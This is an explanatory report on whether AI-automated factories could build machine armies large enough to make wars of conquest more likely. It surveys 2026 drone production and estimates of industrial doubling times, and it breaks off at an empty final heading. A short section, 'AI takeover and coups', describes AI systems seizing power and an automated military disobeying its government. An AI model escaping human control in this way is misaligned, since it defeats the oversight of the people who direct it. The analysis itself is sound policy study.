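# Could AI-run factories build an army large enough to make wars of conquest more likely?

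## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

In a war of conquest, one state tries to take another's territory or to rule the whole country. Since 2023 several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that AI could upset the military balance between states. If AI ran factories with hardly any workers, a government could build an enormous number of weapons within a few years and send them into battle with hardly any soldiers. The worry is that some governments would then attack neighbours they now leave alone.

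Suppose a country of thirty million people borders one of ninety million. AI can do the work of engineers, planners and machine operators, and the smaller country's government invests in factories where robots do the physical work, including factories that build more robots. If output doubles every year, after three years the country makes eight times what it made at the start. The government then devotes a tenth of its output to armed drones, ground robots and missiles. That tenth equals four fifths of everything the country used to make, and the government gets it without conscripting anyone. The larger neighbour still builds its weapons in ordinary factories with ordinary workers. The smaller country demands a border province and a port, and moves its machines to the border.

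### The terms

An automated factory is a plant in which AI plans and directs production and machines do nearly all the physical work. Most industrial robots have fallen far short of this because they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots have lacked competent control, not capable hardware. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. Paying a person to control such a machine from a distance has rarely been worthwhile, but cheap AI control would make using one worthwhile.

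An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that human labour limits such growth today, because a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to run them. If factories could make their own workforce, a country could reinvest its output in more factories and robots, and growth would compound. The usual measure of this growth is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as industrial output or the number of robots takes to double. The part of an economy that makes its own machines without human labour is its autonomous sector.

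Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a set of robot factories that can together reproduce the set, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single robot has to copy itself. In the note, this stage comes after one in which AI directs human workers and makes them more productive, and long before one in which microscopic machines might do the building. The argument about conquest requires only the robot factories.

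An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not autonomous. A machine force is a military force made up mainly of autonomous weapons and robots rather than soldiers, though it would still have commanders and probably many technicians. A head start is how much earlier one state begins automated growth than its rivals.

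### What a large army has needed until now

Historically, a government that wanted a large army needed workers to equip it, soldiers to fight in it, and enough public consent to keep both doing their jobs.

Workers are scarce because people who make shells cannot also grow food or carry rifles. Even a rich country with plenty of factories needs time to move workers into war production. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that American industry took several years to convert in the Second World War. Automation would remove the need for workers more completely than any other need. Binder expects an automated economy to require no defence workers, but other things would become scarce instead, including electricity. He expects power generation to grow relatively slowly at first because expanding it takes so much capital.

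Soldiers are harder to replace, and Binder writes more cautiously of "ever fewer" soldiers rather than none. But needing fewer soldiers matters a great deal for small states. A recruit takes about eighteen years to raise, so no government can quickly increase its number of young adults, but it could order more drones. On Binder's account, a state with few people and an automated industry could field more firepower than a far more populous state without such an industry.

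Machines cannot supply consent to a war, but they can reduce how much of it a government needs. Families with nobody at the front have less reason to object, and drones do not refuse orders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has emphasized the second point. In remarks reported by Business Today (2026), he argued that soldiers can question an unlawful command, while a single leader could in theory control ten million autonomous drones. Governments would still need some consent. A parliament may still have to approve the funding, and the public may dislike the risk of enemy missiles landing at home, even if machines do the fighting abroad.

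### Six claims

The case that all this would lead to more wars of conquest rests on six separate claims.

1. Industry can grow very fast without workers.
2. A government can turn a large part of that industry's output into working weapons.
3. Those weapons can defeat another state's forces and then hold its land.
4. Fighting with machines lowers the human cost to the attacker.
5. Conquest brings the attacker something worth having.
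6. Bargaining and deterrence fail, so that the dispute ends in war.

Each of these conditions can hold without the next one holding. An economy could double every year and still produce few usable weapons. The fastest-growing economy that Binder models produces machinery, materials, energy and more factories. A guided missile needs explosives, sensors and a design that works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Making weapons also slows growth, because it uses resources that could have built more factories. Shulman expects arms production to follow quickly once the industry exists. That seems likely for cheap drones and less so for submarines.

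Millions of working weapons might win battles without securing a country. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised this objection in his second interview with Shulman, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, noting that the Taliban and the Vietcong outlasted an American military with far better equipment. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars but could not suppress an insurgency within the legal and ethical limits they observed. He thinks AI surveillance would make suppression easy for an occupier willing to use it. His answer therefore depends on a second technology and a ruthless government, and depends little on the number of weapons.

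An attacker that wins with machines may still suffer deaths, because robots at the front spare its soldiers but the defender may have missiles that can reach its cities. Even if casualties did fall to almost nothing, conquest could still be a poor use of a machine force. A state whose output doubles every year would gain as much output by waiting a year as by seizing, undamaged, a neighbour with an economy the same size as its own. Some leaders would still want land for reasons other than output, as leaders have in the past.

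Even a state with an army of machines might never invade. The weaker state might hand over the province the stronger one wants, which would be grim but not a war. Or the weaker state might have nuclear weapons, or an ally that has them, which might deter the stronger state. For war to come, the two governments must fail to find terms that both prefer to fighting, and the threat of retaliation must fail to deter the attacker.

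A chain of this many claims can be unlikely to hold even if each claim is likely. For illustration, if each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given all the claims before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 26 per cent. But this calculation makes the case look weaker than it is, because most of the claims could be partly true. Industry that doubled every five years would still leave a stagnant rival behind, though it would take longer. Attackers could also lose fewer soldiers without any industrial explosion, if armies kept replacing soldiers with drones at the present pace of production. A reader who rejects the dramatic version may still have reason to accept a milder one, in which certain attacks become somewhat more tempting.

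### Where the idea comes from

An older version of the argument was about molecular machines instead of robots. In an essay archived by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud considered "assemblers", hypothetical molecular-scale machines that could manufacture goods and copies of themselves. He expected them to shift the balance of power abruptly, and thought the resulting crisis would probably end in rearmament and large-scale war.

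In two interviews in June 2023, Shulman tied the idea more closely to existing industry. He started from car plants and industrial robots, supposed that AI would direct human workers until there were enough robots to replace them, and estimated that the robot population would double in less than a year. If one major power missed such an expansion, he said, "it would be helpless before another one that had undergone it". He was explaining why governments that distrust one another might agree to build robot armies that AI could later turn against them. A year later, in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Wiblin and Harris (2024) asked him about objections to such growth, including the speed of the doublings.

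Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, focuses on rivalry between states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One passage describes "roboarmies", drone swarms and robot factories that could produce billions of drones, but his argument is mostly about the quality of weapons, not their number. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with no great advantage in numbers but a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to have a similar effect. The Gulf War is evidence for the power of better weapons, but it is little guide to what a state could do with far more weapons of the present kind.

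In March 2025, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warned that authoritarian states might expand their industry faster than democracies, because they can reinvest more of what they produce and ignore environmental rules, and that power might shift towards them, perhaps decisively. Forethought's note of May 2025 says that the speed of an industrial explosion matters partly because the leading nation could gain a "decisive economic and military advantage". Forethought labelled the note rough and said that it had less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The general press picked up the military theme in January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wrote that a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones could be "an unbeatable army", though he added that the drones in Ukraine were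 not yet fully autonomous.

Binder's essay of August 2026 states the argument from quantity most plainly. He assumes only AI that can do human work, without new technology or superintelligence, and finds that output could double roughly every year. At that rate, a two-year head start means four times the production. This version is easier to test than Aschenbrenner's because it relies on known ways of making things. It is also narrower, since Binder argues that an automated state would outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, but not that it would attack them. By his account, the machines could make dinner plates as easily as artillery shells, and the choice between the two is political.

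The people who developed this argument know one another's work well. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which employs Binder. Both men had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Forethought's note credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its two ways of estimating the first doubling times. Their agreement about fast growth is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

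### AI takeover and coups

The same robots raise two other dangers. One is that AI systems seize power for themselves. Shulman describes a government giving an order to its largely automated military and the machines not obeying. The other is that leaders use robots against their own citizens. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police under one ruler, and Amodei's swarm could follow every citizen around as well as defeat any foreign army.

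Conquest by a machine force requires neither of these. The machines can do exactly what their commanders want, and the commanders may hold office lawfully and have the support of most voters. But the dangers make each other more likely. A ruler who no longer depends on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has fewer people to persuade before going to war. Shulman thinks fear of a rival's machine force would drive cautious governments to build the robot armies that AI could later take from them.

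## How automated is weapons production today?

In late 2026, people still assemble most weapons by hand, including drones that can fly without a pilot. Several companies have contracts to give robots more of the work. The best-documented contracts each cover a single step, such as shaping an airframe or making a bundle of wires, and people do the rest.

### Drone output in 2026

An army can get millions of drones without an automated factory. Ukraine expects to build 8 to 10 million in 2026, or roughly 22,000 to 27,000 a day, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. The estimate isn't broken down by type, but most are probably small quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars each and that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The estimate is also a forecast by a country at war, which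 has reasons to sound strong.

American numbers are much lower. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the United States made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has a stockpile of about 500,000. A stockpile isn't directly comparable to Ukraine's annual output, but even if American firms had built all of it in one year, it would be only 5 or 6 per cent of what Ukraine expects to build.

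Russia and China publish less. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but that figure is now old and outsiders cannot check it. China gives no comparable number for its armed forces, though its companies make most of the world's civilian drones and many of the parts in the drones Ukraine and Russia fly.

High output of small drones is poor evidence of automation, because each one needs so little assembly. Suppose a worker takes four hours to assemble a quadcopter. Eight million would take 32 million hours, or about 18,000 people working full time for a year, which even a fairly small country could spare. Much more of the labour goes into making the motors, batteries and chips, and into flying the drones afterwards. A government that automated only final assembly would therefore free few people. To build and use a machine force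 without workers or soldiers, it would also have to automate the suppliers and replace the pilots.

### Building a small attack drone

Methods vary between firms, but the division of work is usually something like this:

| Step | What machines usually do | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Cut flat carbon-fibre plates for quadcopters, or mould plastic parts | Bolt the frame together; on larger drones, lay and join composite parts |
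| Motors | Wind the copper coils and, in big plants, do most of the assembly | Mount the motors on the frame |
| Electronics | Place components on circuit boards and solder them | Fit the boards, camera and radio, and join them up |
| Wiring | Cut and strip wire | Bundle the wires, route them and attach connectors |
| Warhead | Fill standard munitions with explosive | Fit the charge and fuse, often near the front |
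| Testing | Run software checks on motors and sensors | Find faults, repair them and fly the drone |

Machines do best with rigid parts that arrive in the same position every time, so wiring is hard to automate. A wiring harness is a bundle of cables, cut to length and fitted with connectors, that carries power and signals around a vehicle. People still make most harnesses by hand because a cable is limp and its end is never in quite the same place twice. During the war in Ukraine, some large truck manufacturers had trouble finishing trucks because they could not get this seemingly minor component.

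Q5D Technologies sells a robotic cell that prints conducting tracks onto parts and assembles wiring harnesses. Its American partner, Molrix, is supplying one cell to SkyFoundry, a US Army programme to build drones by the tens of thousands. Two more are going to the Tobyhanna Army Depot for maintenance and repair work, under a 20-month agreement. At SkyFoundry's planned scale, a fiddly manual job like harness assembly can hold up the whole production line. But three cells are only a trial, and they automate only the work in one row of the table.

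In April 2025, Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* gave two reasons why the other rows were also hard to automate. Factory robots lacked competent control, which Binder also finds missing, and they needed specially prepared floor space. The article mainly described a proposal by researchers in the United States and Singapore to combine 3D printing with robots that perceive what they are doing and learn from earlier jobs. Bingbing Li, one of the researchers, hoped to bring human operation "down to or close to zero", but still expected people to supervise the robots and help them with unexpected problems. The proposal was for future factories. AI has improved a great deal since then, but a weapons maker that wants to use better AI still has to buy and install the machines and prove that the parts are safe to fly.

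### Machina's container factories

The airframe is the step with the most ambitious contract. SpektreWorks makes LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, an American drone that flies into its target and explodes. Its designers reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136, and American forces first used LUCAS in combat during the February 2026 strikes on Iran (Simkins, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran*, 2026). By March, the Pentagon was planning mass production (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026).

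In November 2026 the robotics company Machina received $9 million to prove that its machines can make LUCAS drones at remote sites (Altman 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). The details in UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes* concern only the airframe, although Altman's headline refers to whole drones. The engine, navigation equipment, wiring and explosive have to come from somewhere else.

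Machina has 18 months to show that the system works. It will start with two sites in the continental United States, each with one or two production cells. The plan is to adapt the system later for bases abroad, including in Kuwait. A cell travels in two standard shipping containers, weighs about 54 tonnes and has two robotic arms that form metal into an airframe. Ed Mehr, Machina's chief executive, said the company chose metal over composites because metal is cheaper, easier to get and easier to process automatically.

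One cell can make an airframe in two to five days, depending on the airframe's size. A cell running every day would make between 73 and about 182 a year. The two to four cells in the present contract could make between about 150 and 730 a year. Ten cells, for which the Pentagon would need a separate contract, could make between 730 and about 1,825. Real output would be lower because machines break down and need maintenance.

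Russia launches its own version of the Shahed at Ukraine, and on one night in September 2025 the Ukrainian air force counted more than 800 attack drones and decoys. In a year, ten cells would make enough airframes for roughly one or two such nights. That number equals at most about two hours of Ukraine's expected production of all drones, though most of those drones are far smaller than a LUCAS.

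The airframes are not obviously cheap either. Mehr put the cost of a 12-foot airframe at 15,000 to 40,000 dollars, depending on the design. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يراهن على الذكاء الاصطناعي لإنتاج مسيّرات LUCAS* quotes an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that a complete Shahed costs about 35,000 dollars. At the top of Mehr's range, an American airframe alone would cost more than an entire Iranian drone, though Machina is aiming for the bottom of the range. Machina also still has design work to do. So far it has built a half-size model, which was unstable in crosswinds until the company moved the engine, and the next version may take up to three months.

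Lebanon24 also reported Machina's hope that its method could eventually produce tens of thousands of drones a year, though Mehr said he had no guarantee of further orders. Making 20,000 airframes a year would require between about 110 and 275 cells. Machina was making five cells a year in September 2026, Mehr told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). At that rate, building 110 cells would take 22 years, so Machina would have to build them much faster. Mehr said it was doing so, and the company had raised $124 million the year before, much of it for a third factory. In a statement about a Lockheed Martin missile contract, Machina said this factory was still under development and would have room for up to 50 cells. If all 50 made LUCAS airframes, which is not the plan, they would produce between 3,650 and about 9,100 a year.

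Output is slow partly because the process is flexible. A car plant's press can shape a metal panel in seconds, but it needs a heavy steel die that fits only that panel. Machina's arms need much less special tooling, and Mehr said the same factory could switch from missile fuel tanks to drone airframes. For a government planning a war, the ability to switch may matter more than the current production rate. Factories like this could make civilian goods until the government wanted weapons, then switch without the long retooling that American industry went through in the 1940s. To build a million identical drones quickly, though, a government would probably still use presses and dies.

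### The US Army's own plants

The Army has opened its depots, the government-run sites that repair vehicles and equipment, to the production of drone parts. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* traces the push to the drone war in Ukraine. SkyFoundry is part of the same effort. The Army is trying to learn how to manufacture drones itself, after years in which its units mainly tested and selected drones made by others.

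The largest depot contract with a clear date is for a plant at Red River Army Depot in Texas. The Army hired Hadrian Automation to build it, for $39.2 million at first and up to $80 million in total. According to TXK Today's *Army awards $80 million advanced manufacturing contract for Red River Army Depot*, the plant should be complete by 16 March 2027 and will make components for weapon systems, including small drones. When the Army announced the award, it still had to settle the terms with Hadrian in 90 days of talks.

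If the plant opens on time, it could become one of the more automated parts of American weapons production. Computer-controlled machines have cut metal for decades, and a robot can load and unload them. People at another site will still have to assemble the components into drones.

### Anduril's plant in Ohio

Anduril, an American weapons company founded in 2017, has taken almost the opposite approach to Machina. Its Arsenal-1 plant near Columbus makes the Fury, an autonomous, jet-powered drone that flies in formation with crewed fighters. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) describes 22 workstations with little automation. Workers assemble the structure at the first four, then add hydraulics, fuel systems and avionics, which cause most of the quality problems. Landing gear, wings and engine come later, and the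 last three stations are for testing. With one shift, each aircraft would spend five days at each station, or about 110 days on the line.

John Malone, who runs production at Anduril, left the robots out deliberately. He worked at Tesla when it tried to automate everything on the Model 3, and he said this endangered the increase in output and left the company building cars in a tent in the parking lot. He prefers to have people build the first aircraft and then see which jobs suit a machine. According to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026), Anduril expects to automate painting, transport and materials handling later. These are among the easier jobs for a robot. Malone did not list hydraulics and wiring, which are harder.

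Malone's experience is a good reason to doubt that weapons makers will automate quickly with the robots they have now. New designs keep changing. Anduril went through three versions of the cart that carries the Fury along the line, and it is dropping an adhesive that workers had trouble applying. A technician can adjust to such a change in an afternoon, while engineers may need weeks to alter a robot's program and tooling. This argument would be much weaker if AI could retrain a robot as quickly as a foreman retrains a technician, as forecasts of an industrial explosion assume.

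For now, Anduril is growing by hiring. In March 2026, the company expected its billion-dollar campus to employ about 250 people by the end of the year and more than 4,000 over the next decade, Stone reported for Reuters in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026). About 30 workers started the line. The plant had about 140 by late July, when Anduril showed the first finished Ohio-built Fury, a spokesperson said in WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). The workforce had more than doubled by 19 October, when the company announced that it had more than 300 employees, according to J News Network's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026).

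Ohio has also given Anduril a reason to hire. WVXU reported that the company could receive more than $450 million through a tax credit for creating jobs, on top of $310 million in grants. Anduril could not claim that credit for a factory without workers. Governments often want weapons plants partly because they employ voters, so some plants will be slow to automate even when they can.

The Fury line could make up to 150 aircraft a year if it ran three shifts a day, but Anduril would not tell reporters how many it will build. The company also promises capacity for tens of thousands of autonomous systems, but only once the whole campus is finished, which is expected in 2035 according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. Smaller missiles and interceptors take much less work to build than a jet, so this promise is more plausible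 than the Fury figure alone suggests. But Anduril's savings so far come from simpler design, with aluminium instead of titanium and an engine from the business-jet market, and they don't show that machines can build a weapon without human workers.

### The talks with car makers

Unlike most drone companies, car makers already have big plants full of robots, as well as suppliers who are used to delivering parts by the million. The Pentagon approached Ford and General Motors (GM) in the spring of 2026, when the war in Iran was using up American munitions. Stockman, Boudette and Ismay described those talks in *Pentagon looks to Ford and GM for help* as very early and about components, with no specific project under negotiation.

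By November the talks were about drones. *Detroit Goes To War?*, NDTV Profit's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that GM was considering making drone motors and that officials had also met executives from Ford and from Magna, a Canadian parts supplier. The companies would sell parts to specialised drone makers, but they had signed no production agreements. On the day of the report, Ford confirmed that it had held talks with the Pentagon about military vehicles and other defence products (Gomes, 2026, *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles*).

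The Pentagon says it wants millions of drones over the coming years. Motors would be a sensible place to start, because they are small, identical and already made by machines, and because the Pentagon wants to rely less on Chinese parts. The obstacle is money, because car executives fear low margins or even losses, particularly on small, single-use drones, as Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon Reportedly Taps GM, Ford To Strengthen Drone Production* explains. They also worry that orders will stop when budgets change. The Pentagon has tried to reassure them with talk of larger contracts and a market of $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

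A government that ordered its car makers to produce drones, or paid them whatever they asked, would remove this obstacle quickly. The pace of the American talks is therefore a weak guide to what a determined state could do with the robots it already has. Such a state could probably make far more parts within a year or two, but it would still need people to assemble the weapons.

### How far plants are from running and copying themselves

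Electronics factories come closest to running without workers. The Chinese company Xiaomi says that its smartphone plant in Beijing, which began full operation in 2024, automates all its key processes and can make 10 million phones a year. This is the company's own claim, and "key processes" may not include maintaining machines, bringing supplies and dealing with faults. Like a small drone, a phone contains a camera, a battery, a radio and crowded circuit boards. But Xiaomi's plant makes a few standard models, which is easier to automate than making drones for armies at war, which keep changing the designs to get round enemy jamming. There is little public evidence on staffing in Chinese drone and missile plants, so outsiders could be underestimating how automated they are.

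American arms makers have a strong motive to automate because they cannot find enough workers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, told Congress in September 2026 that the defence industry had as many as 400,000 unfilled jobs in skilled trades, and that the number could reach 2.5 million by 2030, Defense One reported. He was promoting a training programme, so he had reason to choose a high estimate. But even a smaller shortage suggests that robots cannot yet weld, wire and fit pipes at a reasonable price. If they could, firms would be buying them in large numbers, and the Pentagon would have less need to pay for apprenticeships.

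Factories that can build copies of themselves are further off than factories that can run without people. The robot factories in Forethought's note would have to make even their own motors, gears, sensors and chips. Machina's cells shape sheet metal but cannot make the robotic arms they use. The closest example in industry today is the Japanese company Fanuc, which has used its own robots to build new robots for many years. Fanuc still needs maintenance staff, engineers and suppliers, and those suppliers need their own workers. China leads the market in some of the parts that robots need most, such as sensors and actuators (the devices that move a robot's joints), so the United States would also have to replace imports before its robot factories could copy themselves using only domestic parts.

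Robot installations give a rough measure of how far the world is from AI-run factories. *World Robotics 2025*, a report by the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, says that factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. China installed 295,000, more than the rest of the world combined. Japan installed about 44,500, the United States 34,200, South Korea 30,600 and Germany 27,000. Most went into civilian plants, and most do one narrow task such as welding or moving parts.

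About 4.66 million industrial robots were operating worldwide at the end of that year, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. Shulman expects a population of robots that build more robots to double in less than a year. Today's growth also depends on human labour at nearly every stage, from mining the copper to installing the finished robot.

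## How fast could industry grow if machines did all the work?

If machines did all the work in mines, power stations and factories, industrial output could double every one to two years, according to the most commonly used estimates. The first doubling would take longer, probably four or five years, because today's economy mostly makes things other than machines. These estimates assume that AI and robots can already do every job in industry.

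### Why workers limit output

If a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists, ten more lathes would add very little, because nobody would be free to run them. A country has the same problem, so it has little reason to keep adding machines. As Binder points out, people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment.

Now suppose the workshop can also build robots that run lathes as well as the machinists do. Adding ten lathes and ten robots doubles its output, and the bigger workshop can then build twenty of each in the time it once took to build ten, so output compounds. An economy that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years and about 1,000 times as large after ten. Rich economies today grow by 2 or 3 per cent a year and take between 23 and 35 years to double.

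Economists usually expect rich countries to need new ideas to keep growing, because no country can manufacture workers. A country that could manufacture them would grow just by building more of what it already had, so Binder can leave new inventions out of his estimates.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the explosion into three stages: AI directing human workers, robot factories, and nanotechnology.

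While AI directs human workers, it could use phone cameras and microphones to watch each person's work and give immediate advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Output would double as average workers caught up with the best, triple as badly run firms caught up with well-run ones, and double again as office workers who had lost their jobs to AI took up manual work. This guess is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ the best workers, so the estimate counts some of the gain twice. Binder, who has looked at similar data on factories, thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad ones, because the rest comes from things like pricing, location and measurement error. The new manual workers would also need tools and buildings that don't exist yet.

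Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots can do all the physical work, the number of robots would double in about a year. They think nanotechnology might eventually allow machines to double their numbers in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison with animals gives little indication of when anyone could build such machines.

The note calculates the one-year figure for robot factories in two ways. One is to estimate how long American factories would take to produce new equipment worth as much as they are. In 2022, manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought, using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note mistakenly prints both figures in billions.) If manufacturers spent all of that added value on more factories, they would double their buildings and equipment in 5.4/2.6 years,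 or about 2.1. The note's summary table inverts this fraction, which would give about six months, but the text has it right.

Even without better technology, the true doubling time would be somewhat shorter than 2.1 years, because new factories would start producing before the old ones had paid for themselves. With constant reinvestment and no wear, the number of factories would double in about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar leave out this effect. They cut the doubling time from two years to one year or less by assuming that clever AI managers would make factories two to four times as productive. They base this assumption on the same data on good and bad firms that they use for the tenfold gain, so the one-year figure is much less secure than the two-year figure.

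They also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and, if well controlled, perhaps twice as productively, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in 100/240 of a year, or five months. The summary table inverts this fraction too.

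Davidson and Hadshar recognise that five months is too short, because someone would have to build the new robot factories. A robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, since the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in two years, each robot's price would have to cover about five times as much of the factory's cost. But the robots would also have almost five times as long to earn the money as they would in five months, so a doubling time of around two years seems affordable. Davidson and Hadshar put the range at one to two years, then halve it because they assume that half of a robot's cost is pay for engineers and others whose thinking AI could replace. They trust this result less than the one based on factories.

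Both methods give about one year only if they include a large speedup from AI, and the size of that speedup is a guess. Without it, they give closer to two years. The note also isn't quite consistent, since its tables give about one year but its last line on the subject gives "a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar also assume that people consume nothing, so that all output goes into more machines. In an online discussion of Forethought's note, one of them acknowledged that doubling would take five times as long if people went on consuming 80 per cent of output. The note cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods whose numbers have doubled about every two years. But the makers of those goods could draw workers, steel and power from a much larger economy, which a whole economy can't do.

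Growth could speed up if robots became cheaper as firms made more of them. For most industrial goods that Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production, and they expect one to five for robots. Suppose robots double in a year at first, and every three doublings halve both their cost and the time they take to double. The first three doublings take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so a shortage of energy, materials or sites would have to stop it before then.

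### Binder's method

Davidson and Hadshar's factory calculation covers only manufacturing. But factories also need ore, electricity and roads, and a power station ties up far more equipment for each dollar of output than a factory does. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of posts, includes these suppliers by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict, to within about two per cent, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

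Binder uses such tables to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy could keep growing if it reinvested all its output and kept its industries in the right proportions.

An economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One makes machines and the other makes materials. Making one machine a year takes 0.7 machines at work and 0.4 units of materials. Making one unit of materials a year takes 1.4 machines at work. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

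Each machine made per year needs 0.7 machines to build it, and the materials for it need another 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 machines. That makes 1.26 machines in all. An economy with 126 machines would therefore divide them like this:

| Industry | Machines at work | Output in a year | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine works | 70 | 100 machines | 12.6 replace worn-out machines and 87.4 are extra |
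| Materials plants | 56 | 40 units of materials | The machine works use all of it |

The growth rate is 1/1.26 − 0.1, or 0.69 a year. This works like continuously compounded interest, because each new machine starts work at once and helps to make the next one. At this rate, the stock of machines doubles in one year.

With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation, x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Here x lists each industry's output. The matrix A gives the goods that industries use up, D gives the replacements they need for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment they must have in place. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which output covers these needs with nothing left for people to consume.

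A problem in one industry slows this kind of growth but doesn't stop it. If poorer ore doubled the number of machines needed to produce each unit of materials, making one machine per year would take 1.82 machines instead of 1.26. The doubling time would rise from one year to about a year and a half.

### Results for the American economy

Binder applies the method to 398 American industries as they were in 2017, replacing every worker with a robot, a computer or both. The table gives the doubling time in years as he adds more realistic costs. "Round-the-clock staffing" allows for maintenance and other stops, while the last column shows the result if every plant ran every hour of the week.

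| What Binder includes | Present working hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Time to build and install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but machines would still need to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out. How much people would consume depends on politics as much as economics, since a government preparing for war might hold consumption down for years.

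In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. Leontief's success with steel only modestly supports this forecast, because he was predicting five years ahead in an economy that people still ran.

Robots would be only about 1.4 per cent of output. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four people. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at round-the-clock staffing would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Over five years, output would grow about fiftyfold at the lower cost but only about tenfold at the higher cost, before any other costs. Binder nonetheless writes in his August essay that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference to the growth rate.

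Binder thinks his figures are cautious because factories would stop using methods designed for people. Firms could do without offices and car parks, and build cheap equipment that wears out sooner. They could also go back to methods from 1947, which used more workers and less machinery. With these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Each change is plausible, but this estimate depends on several uncertain gains, so the figures in the table are a safer guide.

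### Could chips hold everything up?

Advanced chips are hard to make quickly. Chip plants take years to build and adjust, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. When a reader suggested chips might be the main obstacle, Binder replied that they were a small part of all the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build many more chip plants. He also admitted he had not studied the industry in detail, and that the problem might not show in his tables because it falls within a larger category.

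How fast industry could grow depends largely on how much computing a robot worker needs. On Binder's central estimate, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. A workforce of 100 million would then need about 6 million chips, a manageable number for an industry that already makes millions of them. But Binder's estimate is based on a guess about the computing power of the human brain, and plausible values for that vary by a factor of ten thousand. If a worker needed a hundred times as much computing, the same workforce would need more than 600 million chips, and limited chip production could easily slow growth for several years. Binder expects more efficient AI to reduce this problem, as it has so far.

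### Ore, oil and electricity

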